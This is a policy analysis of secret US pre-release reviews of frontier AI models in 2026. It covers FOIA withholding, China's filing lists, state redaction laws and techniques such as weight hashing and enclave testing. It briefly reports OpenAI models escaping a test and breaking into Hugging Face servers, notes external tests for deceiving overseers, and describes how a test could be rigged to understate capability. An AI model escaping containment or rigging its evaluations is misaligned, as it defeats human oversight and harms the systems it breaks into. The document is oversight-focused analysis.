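OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, the day Anthropic regained part of its access. Instead it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this after it previewed the model's capabilities to them, and chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration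 had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

The accounts of the request and the limited preview therefore come from OpenAI itself, and the account of the clearance comes from press reports. There is weaker support for the claim that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued for records, alleges this in its *Complaint* (2026) "on information and belief", which means that it believes the claim but cannot yet prove it. The complaint is also the source for the often repeated claim that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the directive of 12 June. Anthropic's statement gives the time the letter arrived but no deadline.

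Officials made all these decisions before the framework existed. The order gave them until 1 August to write it, so in June and July neither company could have known what standard its model had to meet unless officials had told the company privately.

### A framework for selected readers

On 3 August an official announced that the framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An unnamed official told Axios that the material was unclassified, but said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it to everyone.

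The next day, officials went through the evaluation framework with leading developers at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Microsoft also attended and that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

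Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. If they are right, many small developers won't be subject to the review. But those developers can't read the exemption to find out where it ends, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that know the terms can plan their next models around them, which gives them an advantage over newcomers who have to guess what the terms are.

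In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

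### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under FOIA on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. By mid-September it had narrowed the request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the scheme's legal authority, and the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

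The first release in the case was 132 heavily redacted pages. Then on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it was withholding every record it had found in the four narrowed categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the letter and the accompanying index.

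| Withheld record | Pages | Date (2026) | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

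The 28 messages in the index show that officials were clearing partners in writing for almost three months, starting five weeks before the date on the framework. Since these decisions are on file, a regulator could publish at least a count of them. The government says the partners come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers for early access. The index does not show how officials choose among them.

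The grounds for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to information that is properly classified. The official might have been mistaken, or the government might have classified the text after the request arrived, which its rules allow in some circumstances. A court could settle the question by reading the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and the government has not published the framework.

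### The September accord

The administration has been much more open about a different set of commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed what Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted the text online the same day.

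The companies that signed the accord agreed to set up internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of the board review the results. The commitments are voluntary, although the text states that it may make sense to make them law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the arrangement (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

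The Super Intelligence Force, a government group, began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed the first dates with the six companies. By 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no binding deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters summary of the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

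The accord covers how companies supervise themselves at all times and does not replace the framework, which covers what the government does before a particular release. An auditor hired under the accord could find that a company's controls work well without learning why officials cleared its latest model or which of its customers they approved for early access. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and the reported terms do not require anyone to publish them. The accord might reduce the number of dangerous releases, but it does little to expose favouritism by officials.

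### Is it a licence?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, because once the government had shut down one company's best models, every other developer knew what might follow if it refused a request. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects to a president holding that power without a statute, published criteria or a route to court. It gives two hypothetical examples of abuse: a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. It does not claim that either has happened.

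Its suspicion of retaliation is better supported. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". On its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy similarly accuses the administration of having punished AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

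The administration answers that developers choose to take part. The order describes collaboration with industry, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the policy mainly as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences. The short delays support this case a little. Anthropic's models were under control for 18 days, and OpenAI had clearance 12 days after its preview began, far less time than approval of a drug or a reactor takes. In a passage Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and the best path to wider availability.

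"Voluntary" fairly describes the order's text but fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request two weeks after a competitor's models had gone offline, and then waited for approval. Whatever its legal form, this was an approval decision in the ordinary sense, and the usual reasons for wanting a public record apply to it.

### The security case for secrecy

Officials have told reporters little beyond the remark about broadcasting. The government gives a fuller defence in the FOIA letter, where it claims that disclosure could reasonably cause "grave damage to national security" and that it cannot separate out any part that would be safe to release.

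Some of the arguments for secrecy are plausible. If developers knew exactly which cyber tasks decide whether a model is covered, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks the government considers most serious. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find organisations with early access to an unusually good hacking tool, and some of these may be small utilities with weak security. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review gathers sensitive details about models in federal systems, and that these details then become a target.

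These arguments support withholding the thresholds and some of the names. They are much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, how long the decision may take, what a developer must submit and whether the developer can appeal. The government has already shown the framework to several of the world's largest companies, and officials call it unclassified, which suggests that security does not require keeping it secret.

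Protect Democracy contrasts these reviews with a security incident in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and two outside research groups had published their own analysis. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a report on a past attack gives away less than publishing a test still in use. But it suggests that people who handle sensitive material can publish much of it when they want to be believed.

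### What the record can and cannot show

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture first requires a definite account of the public interest, which the US record lacks. Without a published standard, nobody can tell whether officials departed from the public interest when they suspended Fable 5 or cleared GPT-5.6.

There is some evidence of industry action. Companies objected to a longer timeline, an unnamed company approached officials before the suspension, and large developers read the framework when others could not. These events would also be normal in an honest process, and they don't show what the companies asked for in private or whether officials changed a decision as a result.

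The outcomes don't show whether the government was captured either. A government captured by the frontier developers as a group would be unlikely to have switched off one member's best models. A government that favoured a particular developer might have, but so might honest officials acting in a hurry after an alarming report. If officials punished Anthropic over its dispute with the Defense Department, that would be an abuse of power, but it would be capture only if other firms had worked to bring it about.

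The government decided which models the public could use, told the affected companies more than it told anyone else, and has resisted a lawsuit seeking the rules. These facts are enough to justify an investigation by Congress, which could demand the 28 messages and check whether particular companies' customers did unusually well.

### China's lists

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices. This is formally a filing, not a licence, but in practice companies wait for the filing to be accepted before they offer a chatbot to the public.

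The company submits a long file. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document that listed 31 risks for companies to assess, from political content to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. A national standard has since replaced it. Under TC260-003, companies had to keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable, and it had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. The file also includes the user agreement and the rules for labelling training data.

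Very little of that file becomes public. The regulator's lists give each model's name, company, province and filing date, but no test scores, conditions or reasons. The first list, in April 2024, contained 117 services, and the total had reached 302 by the end of that year.

The lists also leave out refusals and withdrawn applications, so a reader can't work out what share of companies succeed. They show when a filing went through but not when the company applied, so a reader can't tell whether a well-connected company waited two months while a newcomer waited a year. China's 2022 rules on algorithm filings require officials to tell a company why they turned down an incomplete filing but don't require them to tell anyone else, and US law has much the same gap.

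China still publishes a list of the models that have passed and a detailed account of the tests they had to pass, while the United States publishes neither. Chinese users can check whether a chatbot is on the list, because apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. These disclosures probably do little to help detect favouritism. Many of the tests measure how well a model follows the state's limits on speech, and a Chinese journalist who noticed a suspicious approval would have little freedom to pursue it. In the simple model of deterrence, the lists slightly raise the chance that someone reads the record, but the penalty an official would face if exposed depends almost entirely on the Communist Party.

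### What three tools would have shown

The table shows how the tools from earlier sections would apply to the US decisions if officials put working attack methods, test thresholds and the names of vulnerable partners in a sealed annex.

| Decision | Docket | Statement of reasons | Contact log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A summary of the reported bypass, and tests of whether rival models had the same ability | The legal authority, the standard applied, and why officials chose suspension over a quick repair | Which company raised the alarm, and when officials first warned Anthropic |
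| Restoring access, 26 and 30 June | Anthropic's commitments, and any tests repeated after it made changes | What had changed since 12 June, and why some Mythos 5 users came first | What Anthropic asked for and what officials demanded in return |
| Limiting and then clearing GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | The model version, the tests officials ran and the overall results | Why a limited preview was necessary and why it could end | Who made the request, and whether OpenAI or its rivals lobbied over it |
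| Choosing trusted partners, from 25 June | The selection criteria, and the number of organisations accepted and refused | Why officials refused an organisation, sent to it privately if necessary | Which developers and customers pressed for early access |
| Writing the framework, finished by 1 August | Drafts, companies' comments and the final text | The legal basis, and the case for exempting open models | Who saw drafts before the meeting of 4 August, and what they asked officials to change |

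## Protecting model weights and trade secrets without hiding the decision

A regulator would have to decide what to leave out of a record like this before publishing it. AI developers have good reasons to keep parts of an approval file secret. But a confidentiality claim that protects a model from theft could also hide an embarrassing test result or a request for a favour, and outsiders can't check the withheld pages.

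### What publication would cost

| Material in the file | What publication could cost | What the public could have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone could copy and run the model, permanently | A short code that identifies the weights |
| Training methods and code | Rivals, including foreign ones, could skip expensive research | A general description |
| Security arrangements | Thieves could look for the weakest point | The security standard, and whether an inspector found that the developer met it |
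| Commercial plans | Rivals could learn prices, customers and launch dates early | The launch plans, after launch |
| Test scores | The developer could lose sales; a few results could help attackers | The scores, without the hazardous details |
| Letters and emails to the regulator | Depends on what each one contains | The same letters, with the sensitive passages removed |

When a bad safety score reduces a developer's sales, it does so because customers have learned something true, so the lost sales are a poor reason to keep the score secret. Test results that could be dangerous to publish are a harder case and need separate treatment.

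Letters and emails are probably the most useful material for detecting favouritism, and the hardest to classify. A single email might mention a launch date, a weakness in a data centre's locks and a request to drop a test. The regulator should therefore classify each passage separately rather than the document as a whole.

### Does a public record ever need the weights?

An outsider could not learn from a model's weights whether officials did the developer a favour. She could use them to confirm that the released model is the one the regulator approved, but a short identifying code would do that just as well. She could also repeat the developer's tests, although most of them only require sending the model questions and reading its answers. Looking inside the model for a hidden flaw does require the weights or something close to them, but few people have the skill and the computers for that,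 and a regulator could give some of them supervised access.

Publishing the weights would also release the model permanently. Unlike a bad statement of reasons, which a regulator can correct, weights can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded them.

Open models benefit from scrutiny by many people, and a handful of supervised experts may miss flaws that a crowd would find. A captured regulator may also pick friendly experts. To reduce both risks without releasing the model to everyone, the regulator could appoint more experts and let someone else choose some of them. If the developer plans to publish the weights itself, the docket can link to them after the approval.

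The public record therefore never needs to contain the weights, and the regulator may not need a copy either. Every copy is another target for thieves, and testers can work on the developer's computers if they can confirm which model they are testing.

### Tying a decision to one exact model

Testers can confirm this with the cryptographic hash from the minimum docket, which identifies the weights without revealing them. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, even the two terabytes needed to store a trillion weights at two bytes each. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.

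The testers hash the weights they test, and the regulator publishes the hash in the decision. An inspector can later hash the weights on the developer's servers and compare the two hashes. The regulator should hash the safeguards as well, because filters and standing instructions also affect what a model does.

In the fictional case of Corvane's model Larch 3, the comparison might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

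| Version | Weights | Safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0.2, as approved | 7c1e…94b0 | a85d…21f6 | Corvane may offer it |
| 3.0.3, retrained to write better code | e02a…5d17 | a85d…21f6 | The approval does not cover it until Corvane repeats the tests |
| 3.0.4, with a looser filter | 7c1e…94b0 | 3f90…c8ee | Corvane needs permission to weaken a safeguard |
| 3.0.5, compressed to run on cheaper chips | b613…07da | a85d…21f6 | A short set of comparison tests may be enough |

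A hash of the model weights shows whether they have changed, but not by how much. A trivial adjustment alters the hash as completely as removing all safety training would, so the regulator needs a separate rule for minor updates. A published hash also can't prove that customers are using the approved file, which requires surprise inspections or hardware that reports what it is running.

The regulator could publish a hash of the whole sealed annex on the day of the decision, so that an investigator could check years later that nobody had altered it. A hash alone protects short secrets badly, because anyone can hash every possible value and see which one matches. If the secret is a whole-number score from 0 to 100, there are only 101 values to try. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

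### Testing without exchanging secrets

Sometimes the tester also needs to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data while processing it, so even the computer's owner cannot read the data. The developer loads the weights, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed result comes out. The hardware also signs a record, called an attestation, of which program it ran, and that program can report the hash of the weights.

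Testing a model in a secure enclave works only if the hardware resists tampering. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer may own in a model test. A data centre run by neither side would be safer. Enclaves also suit a fixed list of questions better than a skilled tester who wants to follow up on a strange answer, because everything that tester sees might reveal something about the model.

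Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and runs the test. It then produces a proof that the committed model got the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

The main obstacle is computing time. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one run on each of 400 tasks would take 100 hours. Newer systems are faster, but frontier models are much larger, and a test in which a model works on its own for hours requires far more computation than a single answer. Such proofs cannot cover tests with human volunteers, such as Corvane's novice study.

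Either method can show that a score is genuine. A genuine score on an easy test is worth very little, so the public also needs to know what the test measured and who chose it.

### What FOIA lets an agency withhold

If someone requested a US regulator's approval file, the regulator would apply FOIA's exemptions. Four of the nine matter most here. TTB's *Overview of Exemptions*, from the federal bureau that taxes alcohol and tobacco, gives their wording:

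- Exemption 1 covers defence and foreign policy secrets, provided that they are "in fact properly classified".
- Exemption 3 covers material that another statute specifically protects.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government.
- Exemption 5 covers internal memos, including staff advice. Under *Freedom of Information Act*, the protection for such deliberations does not extend to records more than 25 years old.

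The White House used grounds of all four kinds to withhold its AI framework records.

FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold material but don't require them to (Congressional Research Service, 2020). According to the standard quoted in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, an agency may withhold material only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The agency must also consider releasing part of a record when it can't release the whole.

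The law often prohibits disclosure of company secrets. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal them without legal authority. An official who doubts a company's claim that material is secret therefore risks much more by publishing it than by withholding it, even if the official has no wish to help the company.

"Trade secret" has a fairly narrow meaning under FOIA. According to the Department of Justice guide, some courts require a trade secret to result from innovation or substantial effort and to relate directly to the productive process. Model weights and training code would probably qualify, but a disappointing safety score or a letter asking for a meeting would not. The developer would have to claim those as "confidential" commercial information, which the Supreme Court made much easier in 2019.

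### Argus Leader and the end of the harm test

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. Since 1974 courts had generally treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information later, or cause "substantial harm" to the owner's competitive position. After a two-day trial, a judge found that releasing the figures might harm grocers, but not substantially, and ordered the department to release them. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association appealed instead.

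Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that the harm test appeared nowhere in the statute. Under the ruling, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The dissenting justices would have required the owner to show some harm.

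An AI developer can easily meet the new test because it keeps nearly everything in its safety file private. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, several later courts have made the test even easier to meet by declining to require an assurance of privacy in every case.

A regulator can avoid much of the problem by announcing in advance what it will publish. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises that information loses its confidential character when companies submit it after the agency has told them it will be published. An application form for AI models could state that the test results, conditions of approval and log of meetings will be public. A statute requiring publication would be safer than a notice, because a court might treat information as confidential even if the agency gave no assurance of privacy.

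### Europe's Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. An exception applies under the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and use their powers. They must keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

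Article 78 of the EU AI Act mainly governs what authorities do with the data they receive, and it does not entitle a company to refuse a request just because the answer is a trade secret. But a company can dispute whether the requested data is strictly necessary, and a cautious official may ask for less to avoid the argument. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is therefore partly right that the Act lets trade-secrecy claims obstruct regulators.

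The duty to delete data could cause more trouble for anyone investigating capture. If an authority deletes a developer's test data after closing a review, an investigator who suspects a favour two years later may find only the conclusion. The authority could reasonably say that it needs the data for as long as anyone can challenge the decision. It could also keep a hash of each deleted file, so that an investigator who obtained the developer's copy could check that it matched.

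### Three state laws that let developers redact

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what frontier developers must publish, but none requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while letting the government verify it. For redactions, the state laws rely mostly on trusting developers to withhold only what they should.

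The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers of such models have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose nearly the same duties.

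All three laws let a developer redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The table shows where the three laws differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
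|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who reviews redactions | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned | Nobody assigned, but an outside auditor sees the full text |
| Exempt from public records requests | Reports of critical safety incidents, risk assessments of internal use, and reports from protected employees | Reports of critical safety incidents and risk assessments of internal use | The same three as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |

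California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for publishing a document that does not comply with the law. That presumably covers unnecessary redactions, but someone would first have to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law lets the state's new AI office consider further publication requirements, so the office might be able to tighten the rules on redaction without a new statute.

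Illinois goes furthest. It is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor could presumably ask whether each redaction was necessary. The developer hires and pays the auditor, although the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents.

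The developer then redacts the auditor's report, publishes it within 30 days and sends the state the redacted copy. The law lets the developer redact the report even if state officials ask to see it. The developer could therefore try to redact an auditor's finding that one of its redactions was unjustified.

The exemptions from records requests matter more for detecting capture. The public will get annual summaries of safety incidents with the companies' names removed. These summaries would not show whether officials had been lenient with one developer after a serious incident.

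### What happened with secret chemicals

Companies that can freely hide information tend to hide too much of it, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found with new chemicals. Companies must notify the EPA before they start making a new chemical, and in 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of these notices contained information claimed as confidential. An EPA study in 1992 had already found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. Yet the agency was challenging only about 14 claims a year, mostly over health and safety studies, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged.

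That does not mean nearly all claims were bad, because officials had picked the ones they doubted most. But companies had a reason to overclaim, because a company that lost a challenge had to reveal only what it would have revealed without the claim.

Congress tightened the rules in 2016. A company must now justify many of its confidentiality claims when it makes them, and certify that its statements are true. It does not have to justify claims for sales figures, customers' names or details of the manufacturing process in advance. The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity once the chemical is on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims that need justification. Protection generally lasts ten years, and the company must justify the claim again to renew it. The first claims under the new law reached that limit in June 2026.

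Three other features would suit AI approvals. A company claiming confidentiality must have a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. This is close to the test the Supreme Court removed from FOIA, which shows that Congress can restore that test for a particular industry. Companies generally cannot keep the results of health and safety studies secret. And when the EPA accepts that a chemical's identity is confidential, it assigns a unique identifier so that readers can connect the documents about it. A model's hash could serve the same purpose.

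If officials review a quarter of claims, chosen at random, there is about a 94% chance that they will check at least one of a company's ten unjustified claims. But the company has little to fear if it loses only that claim. An AI regulator could deter overclaiming by reviewing every claim in the file, at the developer's expense, whenever one in the sample fails.

The regulator should also publish the share of each company's sampled claims that it denies. A low denial rate might mean that companies claim carefully or that reviewers accept everything. A second reviewer could find out which by rechecking some accepted claims. If reviewers hardly ever denied one company's claims but often denied similar claims from its rivals, that would be worth investigating as possible favouritism.

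### Who should justify a redaction, to whom and for how long

Whoever wants to keep a passage secret, usually the developer, should have to justify the secrecy, because they know most about the harm disclosure would cause and gain most from avoiding it. A regulator that wants to withhold its own staff's advice should also have to justify doing so, since secrecy can protect officials as well as companies.

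Each redaction should be justified to someone who can read the hidden passage. The regulator can rule on a developer's confidentiality claims first, but a captured regulator would accept them all, so an independent reviewer should recheck a random sample of those rulings and hear appeals, including from outsiders. The same reviewer should rule on all the regulator's own redactions.

The public should still see where each redaction is, how long it is, the legal ground for it and a one-sentence description, such as "two paragraphs on access to the server room". When agencies delete personal details from the final opinions they publish, the U.S. Code already requires them to explain the deletion in writing and generally to mark its extent.

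Information should stay secret only as long as disclosing it would cause harm. Launch plans can become public at launch, while security arrangements can stay secret until the developer has replaced them and the old ones would no longer help a thief. Training methods could stay secret for three years, renewable with a fresh justification, since a ten-year term would outlast the commercial life of almost any model. Secrecy for the weights needs no expiry date. If a developer misses a renewal deadline, purely commercial material should become public after a warning, but the reviewer should check anything that might endanger other people before the regulator releases it.

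Suppose Corvane asked the Authority to withhold a letter because it mentioned the launch date of Larch 3. Under this rule, the Authority would black out the date until the launch and publish the rest of the letter, including Corvane's request to postpone the larger novice test.

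## Dangerous capability findings: what to publish and who checks the rest

A regulator can redact a launch date without making an approval much harder to judge. Deciding what to redact from a dangerous capability finding is more difficult. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the regulator approves it anyway, the public needs a better explanation than usual. But the evidence behind that explanation may help an attacker, and an official who has done the developer a favour could use the danger as an excuse to publish nothing.

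### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom sorts these risks by the kind of information involved. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, since learning that a bomb is possible can encourage others to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. Attackers have countless options to consider, so defenders who discuss their worst weakness in public shorten the search.

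Bostrom also saw dangers in secrecy. An attacker who notices a clumsy attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. He added that policies restricting information "have often served special interests", and that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who insist on secrecy. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it.

He did not try to weigh the harms against the benefits, so his categories cannot settle what a regulator should publish. But they suggest that a test result is too broad to classify as a whole.

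### Four levels of detail

Suppose researchers ask novices to plan a hazardous biological task, some using a model and some using only the internet. A regulator could publish the result at four levels of detail.

| Level | What outsiders could judge | What an attacker could gain | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model crossed a threshold | Whether the approval needs special justification | A hint that the model is worth misusing | Publish |
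| The score, its uncertainty and the comparison group | How much the model helps, and how sure anyone can be | A rough ranking of models | Publish |
| The test design | Whether the test could have found a danger | Possibly, which steps experts think are hardest | Publish the method and seal the list of topics |
| The tasks, prompts and transcripts | Whether the tasks were realistic and the marking fair | Potentially, usable instructions | Seal |

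The fact that a model crossed a threshold is mainly an attention hazard, and an attacker could often guess it from the conditions attached to the approval. Publishing it forces the regulator to explain its decision, but outsiders can't check a simple yes or no. A captured regulator could also set the threshold so high that no model ever crosses it, so the regulator should publish the threshold before testing starts.

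Scores are more useful, but only with a comparison. If novices with the model score 60 out of 100 and novices with the internet score 58, the model barely helps. If the internet group scores 20, the model helps a great deal. With ten people in each group, much of even a large gap could be due to chance, so readers also need the margin of error. Publishing scores carries a real risk, because an attacker could use them to choose between models, although a score from a test with the safeguards switched off is weak evidence of what the public version will do.

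A favour to a developer would be easiest to hide in the test design. Without reporting a single false number, a developer that wanted a low score could give the novices two hours instead of two days, train them badly, or leave the model's refusals on and claim the test measured its full ability. Publishing the number of participants, their training, the time they had and the marking method would reveal all of this and give an attacker almost no help. The list of topics could help an attacker, because it shows which steps experts think are holding attackers back.

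Publishing the tasks, prompts and transcripts would spoil the test for later models, and the material is also what Bostrom calls a data hazard, meaning specific data that creates risk if it spreads. Experts still need to see it, because tasks that are too easy or badly marked can make any score meaningless. For everyone else, the regulator could publish a few harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

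The regulator should seal the same material for every model. If it sealed transcripts only after a dangerous result, attackers could identify the models with dangerous capabilities by the gaps in the docket.

### What developers and governments have published

In 2025 developers published more at the first two levels than the US government did in its 2026 reviews. In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests. In one trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on a plan for a hazardous biological task, and people who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way and disclosed that each group had only eight to ten people, so readers can see that the large gain came from a small trial. It withheld the plans and the detailed marking scheme. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed its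 threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

Outside testers' findings are made public less reliably. OpenAI arranged external tests of GPT-5 that covered the planning of laboratory work, offensive hacking and whether the model would deceive its overseers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, the company said it reports such findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what to report.

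Government testers have also published selectively. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described how dangerous abilities were growing across models, mostly without naming the model behind each result. This warns the public about the general danger but can't show whether one developer got lenient treatment. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a detailed evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did worse than American models on several security tests. The results may well be right, but a government that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and keeps its reviews of domestic ones private gives buyers a lopsided picture.

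A case from 2026 shows how much a reader can lose when a developer leaves out the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that the company had shown to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its AI research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

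The two versions are consistent, though the public one suggests a wider margin of safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

Other regulators have tried to publish part of a file that contains dangerous information. About 12,000 US plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency a plan that estimates how far a toxic cloud could travel in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance. In the late 1990s the agency considered posting these worst-case scenarios online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use them to pick targets, while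 community groups argued that neighbours needed them to press for safer plants.

Congress restricted access to plants' worst-case accident scenarios in 1999, and regulations the next year set up federal reading rooms. A visitor shows identification, reads a paper copy and may take notes but not make photocopies. Each person can see the scenarios for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. The regulations also provided for a service that tells people whether a worst-case accident could reach a particular address, without giving them the scenario.

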